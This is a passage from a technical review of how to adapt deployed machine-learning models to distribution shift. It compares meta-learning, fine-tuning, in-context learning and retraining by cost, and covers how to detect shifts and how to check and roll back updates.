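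Training from scratch usually did worse than using pretrained models on the simulated tasks. On the real recordings, it did better when each task had plenty of data, but worse when the training tasks had at most 20 examples per class and fine-tuning had at least five. Myren and colleagues suggest that more training data made the pretrained models harder to adapt to a very different distribution.

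The from-scratch networks may also have won partly because they had three times as many labels. Their training data increased along with the meta-training data, to as many as 150 examples per class, while fine-tuning never used more than 50. The numbers for the real recordings are hard to reconcile. Each class had 300 recordings and evaluation used 250, which leaves 50 for training. Either the from-scratch networks received fewer examples than the general description implies, or they trained on some of the evaluation recordings.

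The accuracy comparison also used each model's best step, chosen on the evaluation data. This hides the accuracy lost by stopping too early or too late, so it favors the less stable method, which was usually ordinary fine-tuning. In practice, meta-learning's lead could be larger than reported.

Even the largest network tested is tiny by current standards, and the number of training tasks was the same throughout. The results are therefore good guidance for a small model in a sensor, but they aren't enough to choose a method for a large pretrained model. If the trend with size continued, meta-training would add little to a large model.

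### Adapting through the context

Large pretrained models can also adapt by in-context learning, which uses labelled examples in the input and does not change the weights. A crew could switch a suitable model from one site to the next by replacing 20 photographs in the input, and could undo the change by removing them.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning and in-context learning with one formula. Both turn a context c, such as the support set, into adapted parameters θ(c) and then predict f(x; θ(c)). Fine-tuning stores θ(c) as new weights, whereas in-context learning keeps the stored weights fixed and uses the context to change the calculation while the model runs.

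For squared loss, a linear last layer and fixed features, Yao and colleagues prove that both approaches amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It predicts

$$\hat y(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

where y holds the known labels, k(x) the similarity of the new input to each known example, and K the similarities among those examples. The constant λ limits how closely the prediction follows any single label. With one known example, a similarity of 1 to itself and λ = 0.25, a label of 2 gives a prediction of 1.6 for an identical input and 0.8 for one that is half as similar. Large transformers don't meet the conditions of the proof exactly, but it makes clear why fixed weights are compatible with learning from new labels.

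In-context learning can emerge from ordinary training on large amounts of text, but developers can also train for it directly, as Vettoruzzo and colleagues did with images. Each training example is then a whole task, and an ordinary gradient step improves the model's prediction for that task's query. The outer loop is the same as in MAML, but a single pass through the network replaces the inner gradient steps.

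### TabPFN and data that drift

TabPFN applies this to tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. It takes the complete training table as context and predicts the missing labels. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D_{\text{context}})\bigr]$$

where p is the process that generates the tables and q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The best possible model under this objective makes the Bayesian prediction: it weighs every process that could have produced the table by how well it fits the context.

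The result depends on what p includes. Suppose every synthetic task has a rate of positive labels of either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. A real table has a true rate of 50%, and 11 of its first 20 labels are positive. A rate of 80% is then 16 times as likely as 20%, so the model predicts a rate of 76%. More data won't fix this, because no synthetic task had a rate of 50%. Dymond's requirement of known unknowns therefore also applies to the design of the synthetic data.

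*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) added change over time to that process. Each synthetic table comes from a random causal graph, in which every variable depends on a few others plus noise. A second random graph takes time as its input and changes the strength of some of those links. Every row has a time label, and the model has to predict rows from later periods.

It can therefore continue a trend. If a variable's effect was 0.5 in January, 0.6 in February and 0.7 in March, a model that pools the months would use about 0.6 for April, while one that extrapolates the trend would use 0.8. If the effect falls back to 0.6 in April, the pooled estimate is right and the extrapolation is off by 0.2.

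On 18 small datasets, accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest baselines, which included boosted decision trees and the original TabPFN. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose from 0.786 to 0.832, and calibration also improved. Training and prediction together took 10.9 seconds on average.

The result is notable because methods for handling shift in tabular data have a poor record. Helli and colleagues cite Wild-Time, a benchmark of changes over time on which none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training. However, eight of their own 18 datasets were synthetic, and they trained on graphs that shift gradually. An abrupt change, such as a new hospital policy, may not resemble anything in the training data. The comparison also dates from 2024, so a team should include current tabular models in its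 own test.

### Test-time training of language models

Users can also update a language model's weights just before it answers. The model learns by predicting the next word, so it can train on any text without labels. A company whose maintenance reports are full of unfamiliar jargon could train the model for a few gradient steps on the unlabelled reports. If the company had ten labelled reports, it could build ten small training exercises, each using a different report as the question and the other nine as context. The company can discard the new weights after the model answers.

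This lets the model use more text than fits in its input, but each update takes time and can overfit. Learning to predict the words of a report may also do little for the main task. The update helps only if its gradient broadly agrees with the main task's gradient, as with the rotation task in Sun and colleagues' test-time training.

Developers can meta-train the starting point for such updates by treating each document as a task:

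$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_d\Bigl[L_d^{\text{later}}\bigl(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_d^{\text{early}}(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The model takes a gradient step on the early part of a document, and the outer loop scores the updated model on the later part. This is MAML's objective with text in place of support and query sets. MT3's results on images are a reason to try it, but with caution, because MT3 gained little over a jointly trained classifier that never adapted. A fair test of a language model needs two baselines, a jointly trained model that does not adapt and in-context learning with the same text.

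### Who supplies the large corpus

Dymond's claim that meta-learning needs large amounts of data applies to pretraining too. In their comparisons, Chen et al. and Tian et al. trained the ordinary model on the same images as the meta-learners, so choosing the ordinary model saved no data.

Pretrained models save a team most of the work of building a training corpus when someone else has already done the pretraining, and one corpus can serve many users. The hospital and satellite tests started from CLIP, and the Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet. Drift-Resilient TabPFN required millions of synthetic tables, but its developers generated them once, so its users don't have to. The team still has to collect labels from the new conditions and enough data to test the result.

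A team that downloads a pretrained model often doesn't know how common snow was in the model's training data, so the team can't raise that share or work out how much worse the average error might become.

A model may score well under a "new" condition because it has already seen that condition in training. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point out that some studies treat MiniImageNet and TieredImageNet as separate sources, though both come from ImageNet. MiniImageNet's classes also include the house finch and the robin, so the bird test by Chen and colleagues changed the level of detail more than the subject. A team using a model pretrained on images from across the web usually can't list the overlaps between its training and test data.

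If the pretraining data contained snow, the drone will probably cope better with snow, but its test score then gives little evidence about how it will cope with conditions that nobody has recorded. TabPFN avoids part of this problem because it is trained on synthetic data, so it can't have memorised the real tables it is tested on.

A team can get better evidence by testing the model on its own unpublished recordings, made after the model's training data ended. If accuracy is much lower on these than on a public benchmark for the same job, the team should plan with the lower figure. One possible explanation for the gap is that the benchmark overlaps with the training data.

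### Matching the method to the situation

The table lists suggestions for what to try first. The amounts are rough because they come from tests on particular datasets. Wherever labels are available, refitting the last layer of an ordinary pretrained model is a low-compute baseline that any other choice should have to beat on held-out conditions.

| Labels from the new conditions | Model | Time allowed | Kind of shift | Method to try first |
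|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but sensors measure the error | Small controller | Milliseconds | A few physical quantities change | Meta-trained features with a few adjustable coefficients |
| None | Any, if the training data divide into known groups | Seconds | The inputs reveal the new rule, as with a new writer | Meta-trained adaptation to unlabelled batches |
| None from the coming period, but a dated history | Pretrained tabular model, small table | Seconds | Gradual drift | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
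| 1 to 10 per class | Small network, up to about 25,000 parameters | A few gradient steps | New task related to the training tasks | Reptile or first-order MAML |
| 1 to 10 per class | Large pretrained network | Minutes | New classes in similar images | Frozen features with a new last layer |
| A few examples that fit in the input | Large model able to learn in context | Seconds | New task in a familiar format | In-context learning |
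| A small set balanced across the misleading cue | Large pretrained network | Minutes | Broken spurious correlation | Refitted last layer |
| From one per class to about 1,000 in total | Large pretrained network | Minutes to hours | New camera, noise or lighting | Fine-tuning of the first layers |
| Hundreds or more | Large pretrained network | Hours | New subtypes or regions | Fine-tuning of the middle or later layers |
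| Thousands | Large pretrained network | Hours | Several changes at once, or an unknown kind | Fine-tuning of all layers |
| More than 50 per class | Small network | Hours | Very different from all the training data | Training from scratch, compared with fine-tuning |
| Thousands, plus old data with valid labels | Any | Hours to days | Old conditions will return | Retraining on old and new data |

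## Working out the cost

Often more than one method would work, and the choice then depends on what each costs over the life of the system. The table separates one-time costs from those that recur at every shift.

| | Paid once, before deployment | Paid at each shift |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings for every training task and for held-out test tasks | Recordings from the new conditions |
| Labels | Labels for every task, unless the tasks come from unlabelled data | A support set, plus labels for checking |
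| Computing | Meta-training, usually several times to choose the settings | Adaptation or retraining |
| Delay | A later launch | Errors until the updated model is running |
| Staff | Designing tasks and collecting the data | Checking, approving and installing the update |

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, so papers report it most often. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the staff time for collecting and cleaning data and deploying the model, and notes that a new model generally brings more risk.

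The ORBIT dataset shows how much work the first row can involve. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) collected it to train phone apps that learn to recognise a blind user's own belongings, such as keys or a particular remote control. They ran user studies to design the recording procedure, obtained ethics approval and built an accessible app. They received 4,733 videos from 97 people, but only 3,822 videos from 77 people met the requirements. After they merged some small contributions and set users aside for validation and testing, 44 users remained for training, each a source of tasks.

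The accepted videos total only about 25 hours, so recording time was probably a small part of the effort. Massiceti and colleagues found that training on existing few-shot datasets wasn't enough for good performance on these videos, which is a reason to collect videos like these.

### Why meta-training runs out of memory

Bohdal (2023), in *Meta-Learning Algorithms and Applications*, calls high computing cost the key downside of meta-learning. In full MAML, memory is often the first limit. One task's outer gradient has a bracket for each of the K inner steps:

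$$\Bigl[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H_k)\Bigr]\,g$$

As in the one-step formula, α is the inner step size and g is the query-loss gradient. H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at step k. The computer works through the brackets from the last step back to the first. Each bracket depends on the network's internal values at that step, so the computer must store those values for all K steps until the inner loop has finished.

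Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, measured the effect with a four-layer network on 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps, at roughly 0.75 GB per step, and filled the 12 GB of memory on a graphics processor (GPU) at about 16 steps.

Several methods avoid this, and a one-parameter model illustrates their drawbacks. If αH is 0.1 at each of five steps, the exact product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

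- First-order MAML replaces every bracket with 1, so the product is 1.
- Truncated MAML keeps only the last L brackets. With L = 2, the product is 0.81.
- Binomial MAML multiplies out the brackets and keeps the terms up to order L. With L = 2, this gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60.

Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026) proposed the binomial version in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*. It works well when αH is small, because the terms it drops are then tiny. It calculates several terms at once, so it needs a processor with many cores.

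Rajeswaran and colleagues' implicit MAML changes the inner loop instead. It adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the starting point, then runs the loop until it has almost minimised the total loss. With one parameter and a support loss of curvature h, moving the starting point by 1 moves this minimum by λ/(λ + h), whatever path the inner loop took, so the computer doesn't have to store the path. The method introduces some error whenever the inner loop stops short of the minimum. Larger networks also need a second iterative calculation, which adds more error.

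The table shows how the time and memory needed to compute the outer gradient grow, according to Zhang, Mountain and colleagues. For implicit MAML, L is the number of iterations in that second calculation. The last column gives the average over four tests on MiniImageNet and TieredImageNet, with K = 5 and, where it applies, L = 2.

| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with | Accuracy lost compared with full MAML |
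|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAML | K | K | – |
| First-order MAML | Neither K nor L | Neither K nor L | 2.1 points |
| Truncated MAML | L | L | 0.9 points |
| Implicit MAML | L | Neither K nor L | 3.1 points |
| Binomial MAML | L | K − L + 1 | 0.6 points |

The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 is too small to rank the truncated and binomial versions, because the individual accuracies have stated deviations of 0.5 to 1 point. Zhang and colleagues also stopped all training after 20,000 updates, when full MAML had converged but the approximations might not have. The losses may therefore partly reflect slower convergence, and a team that can train for longer may lose less.

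Implicit MAML did much better in tests by its developers, Rajeswaran and colleagues. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, its two versions reached 94.5% and 96.2%, compared with 95.8% for full MAML and 89.4% for first-order MAML. But they used 16 to 25 inner steps on Omniglot, while the 2026 comparison used five. Five steps probably left the inner loop too far from its minimum for the implicit formula to be accurate. Implicit MAML is therefore worth considering when adaptation needs many steps, which is also when full MAML runs out of memory.

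### Large images and long training runs

Memory use also depends on the images. Even a method with no inner gradient steps, such as a prototypical network, normally has to keep the internal values for a task's entire support set until it has calculated the outer gradient. This memory grows in proportion to the number of support images and to the square of their width (Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021, *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images*). Going from 84 to 224 pixels wide takes about seven times as much memory per image, and some tasks have 1,000 support images.

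LITE runs every support image through the network but calculates gradients for only a random few. If it calculates them for 40 out of 1,000 images, it multiplies those gradients by 25 to make up for the missing ones. The result is correct on average but noisier than the full gradient.

The noise reduces accuracy, but the saved memory allows larger images. Bronskill and colleagues tested this with Simple CNAPs, a meta-learning method that adapts in a single pass through the network. On the Meta-Dataset tests with 84-pixel images, computing gradients from 40 images per task lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.6%. With 224-pixel images and the same number of gradient images, accuracy was 73.9%. Larger images did not improve accuracy on datasets whose original images are small, such as Omniglot, where enlarging them adds no detail.

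Meta-training with LITE took about 20 hours on one 16 GB GPU. CTX, an earlier method that also trained on 224-pixel images, took seven days on eight GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $40 with LITE and $2,700 with CTX. This comparison is rough because the networks and hardware differ. A team that meta-trains a small network may spend far more on collecting and labelling tasks than on computing.

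### Adapting on a device or retraining on a server

Bronskill and colleagues also measured the cost of learning a new user's objects from ORBIT videos. All four methods in the table used the same small network, EfficientNet-B0, with 224-pixel images. The MAML version is first-order, and accuracy is measured on single frames of cluttered scenes.

| Method | Operations (trillions) | Time | Accuracy |
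|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer, 50 steps | 121.0 | 140 s | 63.1% |
| MAML, 15 steps | 36.3 | 118 s | 64.6% |
| Prototypical network with LITE | 1.2 | 1.7 s | 66.3% |
| Simple CNAPs with LITE | 3.4 | 2.9 s | 65.6% |

The prototypical network needed a hundredth of fine-tuning's operations and about an eightieth of its time. MAML needed 30% of fine-tuning's operations but 84% of its time, so operation counts can be a poor guide to delay.

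The comparison overstates how much computation fine-tuning needs. The operation count equals 50 forward and backward passes through the entire network, even though only the last layer changed. If the images stay the same between steps, the team could store the features after a single pass, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. That would take about 1.2 trillion operations, plus very few to fit the last layer. The hundredfold saving therefore applies mainly to fine-tuning that changes the earlier layers. Some of those methods need far more computation still, and Bronskill and colleagues cite one that takes up to 20,000 steps per task.

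*Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) similarly reports that its method, UpperCaSE, needed orders of magnitude fewer operations than fine-tuning. UpperCaSE was meta-trained without ORBIT videos, yet its frame accuracy was 2 points higher than fine-tuning's on simple scenes and about the same on cluttered ones. This qualifies the earlier finding that other datasets aren't enough, so a team should test a model trained on public data before it pays to collect its own.

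These measurements allow a rough estimate of the time needed on a phone, though they don't come from phones. Suppose a phone can sustain 0.1 trillion operations per second. It would need 12 seconds for the prototypical network, 6 minutes for MAML and 20 minutes for the 50 steps of fine-tuning. MAML and fine-tuning would also need more memory, because gradient steps require stored internal values.

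A server is faster, but the user has to upload the data first. An average ORBIT user recorded about 45 videos of single objects, roughly 1 GB in total. Uploading them at 10 megabits per second would take 13 minutes, much longer than the 140 seconds of fine-tuning. Adapting on the phone also works without a connection and keeps videos of the user's home private.

Retraining on a server works better when many devices face the same change. If a software update alters the colours on 50 identical cameras, adapting each one separately with 20 labels would take 1,000 labels. The team could instead use those 1,000 labels to retrain one shared model, then check it once. If each camera faces a different change, the shared model may suit none of them well, and separate adaptation makes more sense.

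### When retraining pays

A team that retrains also has to decide how often. Retraining at fixed intervals is simple but wastes money when nothing has changed. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), Amazon's description of its own monitoring product, includes a simulation in which retraining triggered by measured error gave a better trade-off between error and number of retrains than fixed intervals did. Such a trigger needs recent labels and doesn't take the price of retraining into account.

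*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, an algorithm that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of answering queries with an outdated model. On synthetic data, CARA performed similarly to the best retraining schedule chosen in hindsight.

Regol and colleagues generalised the problem. Let c be the cost of one retrain, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. Over T periods with r retrains, the total cost divided by eN is

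$$\alpha r+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error rate}_t,\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}$$

For example, if retraining costs $3,000, an error costs $1 and the system makes 10,000 predictions a week, α is 0.3. Retraining saves money if it lowers the error rate by more than 5 percentage points for six weeks, since 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. If fast adaptation cuts the cost of an update to $100, α falls to 0.01, and a one-point improvement covers that cost in a week. Fast adaptation can therefore be worthwhile for improvements too small to justify a full retrain.

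Regol and colleagues also proved that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. With α = 0.3 and L = 0.02, the limit is about 0.1 over four weeks, so the team shouldn't retrain at all. Over 12 weeks, the limit is 8. A team can only estimate L from past data, so the limit is a rule of thumb.

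The UPF method chooses retraining dates using a short history of datasets and the models trained on them, which covered seven periods in the main tests. It fits a simple regression that predicts a model's error from its training date, the date of use, the time between them and a summary of the distribution shift. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining, and retrains if the estimate with retraining is lower.

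They tested the method on five real and two synthetic datasets. The table compares its cost, combined over a range of values of α, with that of the best rival method on each dataset and that of an ideal schedule computed with all future errors known.

| Dataset | Compared with the best rival | Compared with the ideal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of wild animals | 18% lower | 22% higher |
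| Synthetic, concept shift | 8% lower | 7% higher |
| Electricity prices | 5% lower | 6% higher |
| Game reviews | 0.4% lower | 0.6% higher |
| Synthetic, covariate shift | 0.3% lower | 3% higher |
| Genuine and fake Yelp reviews | 0.1% lower | 1% higher |
| Flight delays | 0.5% higher | 3% higher |

The savings were substantial on three datasets and negligible on the others, where CARA did about as well. On flight delays, CARA was slightly but significantly better, which contradicts the abstract's claim that UPF "consistently outperforms" existing methods.

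On the electricity data, UPF's advantage over ADWIN, a method that retrains whenever it detects a shift, was larger when the retraining cost was high. At α = 0.9, the total cost was 2.69 for UPF and 3.27 for ADWIN. At α = 0.1, the totals were 2.24 and 2.47. UPF still retrained too rarely at the lower setting, averaging 2.5 times compared with 5.6 for the ideal schedule.

Few teams know α exactly. In a test on the game reviews, UPF's cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate of α was far off, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates. This was an easy test, since even the worst method on that dataset cost only 11% more than UPF. A team with more at stake can run the calculation with a low and a high estimate of α and see whether the decision changes.

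### A break-even calculation

The following example uses invented prices. A team can meta-train a model for $40,000. At each shift, it can then retrain for $3,300 or use fast adaptation for $110:

| Cost of one shift | Retraining | Fast adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at $1 each | $1,000 (1,000 labels) | $20 (20 labels) |
| Computing and checking | $300 | $40 |
| Losses while waiting, at $500 a day | $2,000 (4 days) | $50 (2.4 hours) |
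| Total | $3,300 | $110 |

Suppose a share p of shifts is of a kind the team foresaw and included in meta-training. Fast adaptation works for these. For the rest, the team tries it, finds that it has failed and retrains anyway, so it pays for both. The average saving per shift is

$$3{,}300-\bigl[110+3{,}300(1-p)\bigr]=3{,}300p-110$$

If the team foresaw every shift, it saves $3,190 per shift and recovers the $40,000 after 13 shifts. It needs 26 shifts to break even if it foresaw half of them, and 56 if it foresaw a quarter. If it foresaw fewer than about 3%, it loses money on the average shift and never breaks even.

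With one shift a month, 56 shifts take more than four and a half years, and the team may want a new model by then anyway. If it expects to replace the meta-trained model after two years, it must recover the cost within 24 shifts, which requires having foreseen at least 54% of them. Dymond's limit to known unknowns therefore matters economically too, because unforeseen shifts reduce the number of times meta-training saves anything, though they don't make it useless.

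The next table varies the price of labels and the cost of delay.

| Prices | Retraining | Fast adaptation | Shifts to break even, p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3,300 | $110 | 13 | 26 | 56 |
| Labels at $0.10 | $2,400 | $92 | 18 | 37 | 79 |
| Labels at $5 | $7,300 | $190 | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| Labels at $5, meta-training at $120,000 | $7,300 | $190 | 17 | 35 | 74 |
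| Delay costs nothing | $1,300 | $60 | 33 | 68 | 151 |
| Delay costs $2,000 a day | $9,300 | $260 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Expensive labels help the case for meta-learning only if the team already has labelled tasks or can build them from unlabelled data. Fast adaptation uses few labels, but the fourth row also includes the labels for meta-training. If the original $40,000 paid for 20,000 labels at $1 each and $20,000 of other work, a price of $5 per label raises the total to $120,000. Break-even then comes later than in the original example.

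The cost of delay does not have this side effect. Even if it foresaw every shift, a team that sorts archive photographs and loses nothing by waiting four days would need 33 shifts to break even, compared with five for a team that loses $2,000 a day.

These figures assume that full retraining is the only alternative. Refitting the last layer of a pretrained model might also cost about $110 per shift, without the $40,000 for meta-training. If refitting works for a share q of shifts, meta-training saves only $3,300(p − q) more per shift than refitting does. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, break-even moves from 26 shifts to 122. If the two methods handle the same shifts, the team never recovers the $40,000. It should therefore measure both shares on held-out tasks before it pays for meta-training.

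The calculation also assumes that the team notices at once when adaptation has failed. Suppose a quarter of failures go unnoticed for two weeks, and each of these costs $500 a day, or $7,000 in total. With p = 0.5, this happens at one shift in eight and adds an average of $875 per shift. The saving drops from $1,540 to $665, and break-even moves from 26 shifts to 61. Spending more than $40 on checking each adaptation could easily be worthwhile.

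## Deciding when to adapt, checking the result and undoing it

A team that adapts a deployed model has to find out whether the adaptation worked, and it needs a way back if it didn't. A cautious procedure has five steps:

1. Detect that the data have changed.
2. Judge whether the change is of a kind the team prepared for.
3. Adapt a copy of the model and leave the original in service.
4. Compare the copy with the original on labelled examples that played no part in the adaptation.
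5. Release the copy if it is better. Otherwise keep the original or use a fallback, such as passing doubtful cases to a person.

A flight controller that adapts many times a second can't stop for the fourth step, so its developers have to test the adaptation rule beforehand. Slower systems have time for all five steps. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the whole procedure on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to route a customer's message. Saeed and colleagues updated them by ordinary fine-tuning, but a meta-trained model needs the same checks.

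### Detecting a shift

The available signals are the inputs, the model's outputs and, eventually, the correct answers. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each text lay from familiar texts in the model's internal representation, and tracked the model's confidence and how often it predicted each answer.

One unusual input proves little, so detectors add up the evidence. A standard method called CUSUM keeps a running total:

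$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds its normal value, and k is an allowance for noise. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about ten inputs.

The table shows how often four detectors noticed a complete change of conditions in tests of the smaller model.

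| Signal | New subject area | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Altered answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97% | 98% | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Highest probability | 98% | 98% | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 33% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency of predicted answers | 97% | 94% | 95% | 70% | 6% |

The distance and confidence detectors missed every change in class frequencies because each input still looked ordinary. Counting the predicted answers revealed the change after about 37 inputs. A team therefore needs at least two detectors, one for the inputs and one for the predicted answers.

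False alarms add up too. If a team runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day and four real shifts occur in a year, it will get about 18 false alarms and at most four true ones.

Some shifts do not change the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which random errors corrupt only the labels. Tan and colleagues point out that the link between a data source and a label can change even if neither becomes more or less common. Suppose the rate of a diagnosis falls from 80% to 20% at one hospital and rises from 20% to 80% at another of equal size. The overall rate stays at 50%, so a monitor of overall frequencies would not detect the change.

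Labels can reveal such changes, but they may come late. For example, a lender learns of a loan default only months after the lending decision (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*).

### Harmless shifts and broken pipelines

An alarm from an input detector means that the data have changed, but the model may still perform as well as before. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, distance from familiar inputs was almost useless for predicting which answers were wrong. It scored 0.54 at ranking errors for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, where 0.5 is chance.

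*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues look for such shifts with a method called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). D3M draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all compatible with the training data, and records the largest disagreement between their predictions and the model's own. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually large compared with the disagreement on familiar data.

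With 50 unlabelled inputs and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on familiar data, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images from other hospitals, 74% in a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 69% in heart-disease records. With ten inputs, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the accuracy of a model trained on earlier records had hardly changed, D3M raised few alarms. But a method based on disagreement can't detect a problem when all the versions of the model make the same mistake.

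Whether to adapt also depends on the cause of the shift. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, in which case the team may need to retrain the model. It may also fall because a failed database join fills in zeros. The team should then repair the join, since adaptation would teach the model to rely on false zeros.

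If the cause is real and of an expected kind, the team can compare the size of the shift with the shifts in its held-out tasks. If the sizes are similar, adaptation is worth trying but may not help. A drop in accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. An earlier version of Saeed and colleagues' procedure adapted only when it detected drift or a loss of accuracy. It skipped a set of customer requests on which the smaller model was doing no worse than usual, although an update would have raised held-out accuracy by 18 to 26 points.

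### Estimating accuracy without labels

Importance weighting estimates current accuracy from old labelled data. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on daylight images and 70% accurate on dusk images, and 10% of the old images were taken at dusk. Its overall accuracy on the old images was 92.5%. If the share of dusk images rises to 60%, the estimate falls to 80%. The estimate is correct only if accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

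Leest and colleagues tested this assumption on the subscriber model. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new inputs to old ones and assumes the outcomes have stayed the same. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its predicted leavers who really leave.

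| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it did worse than assuming no change. When both causes were present, both did worse than assuming no change. A team that doesn't know the cause shouldn't trust either estimate.

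Other methods use the model's predictions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate. A team would get a similar margin of error from 60 labelled examples if the model were 80% accurate. This is precise enough to help decide whether to investigate, but too coarse to confirm a gain of a few percentage points. The method compares predictions with the label frequencies in training, so its estimates could be wrong if the true frequencies have changed.

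*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that distribution shift amplifies a model's biases, which weakens estimates of its performance based only on its outputs. The paper adds a large outside model to the estimation and reports better estimates on a range of datasets. Both models may still miss the same errors.

Meta-learning can also train the accuracy estimator. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) meta-trains an evaluator that, after a few adaptation steps on a labelled dataset, predicts a model's accuracy from a summary of the shift. The evaluator will probably work best on shifts like those it was trained on, so it may fail in the same unforeseen conditions as the model it evaluates.

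### Checking the copy on a few labels

Suppose the drone crew adapts a copy with 20 labelled photographs, then labels 20 more and finds that the copy gets 16 right. The measured accuracy is 80%, but the true accuracy could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

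where p̂ is the measured accuracy, n the number of labels and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. Twenty labels can be enough to adapt a meta-trained model, but they are too few to tell a mediocre result from a very good one.

| Labels for checking | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
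| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many labels. The intervals also assume a random sample, so 20 photographs of one street provide less information than 20 from across the site.

The crew can't reuse the adaptation photographs for this check. The copy has already been fitted to their labels, and a flexible enough model could memorise all 20 and score 100% while being no better than before on new photographs. Choosing the copy with the highest check score also makes that score too optimistic. If ten copies are all 70% accurate and make independent errors, the highest score among them on 20 labels will be about 85% on average. The crew needs fresh labels to measure the chosen copy's accuracy.

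To decide whether to release the copy, the crew only needs to know whether it is better than the original. Testing both on the same photographs makes this easier, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Suppose the original gets 12 of the 20 right and the copy gets 16. If the copy corrects four errors and makes no new ones, a sign test gives a 6% chance that two equally accurate models would produce a result at least this good. If it corrects six and makes two new ones, the chance is 14%, although the scores are the same.

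This suggests a check that needs fewer labels for a two-class model. The crew runs both versions on 1,000 unlabelled photographs and labels only photographs on which they disagree. Exactly one version is right on each of these, so every label helps to compare them. Suppose they disagree on 150 photographs, the crew labels a random 40 of these, and the copy is right on 27. The estimated gain is about 5 percentage points, and if the two versions were equally accurate, the copy would be right on 27 or more of the 40 about 2% of the time. If the crew had instead labelled 40 photographs drawn at random from all 1,000, about six would have been disagreements. The method can't estimate overall accuracy, because both versions may be wrong where they agree.

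### Releasing the copy or rolling it back

Saeed and colleagues released an update only if it passed two checks. A sign test on 80 held-out examples had to give a probability below 10%, and accuracy on earlier conditions could fall by at most 5 points.

With the smaller model, this rule accepted all the useful updates, which gained 11 to 33 points on the held-out examples. It rejected every update in a control test where nothing had changed. With the larger model, it rejected an update for classifying financial tweets in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with 80 examples. Methods that always updated ended at 69% to 73% accuracy on the tweets, compared with 66% under the rule.

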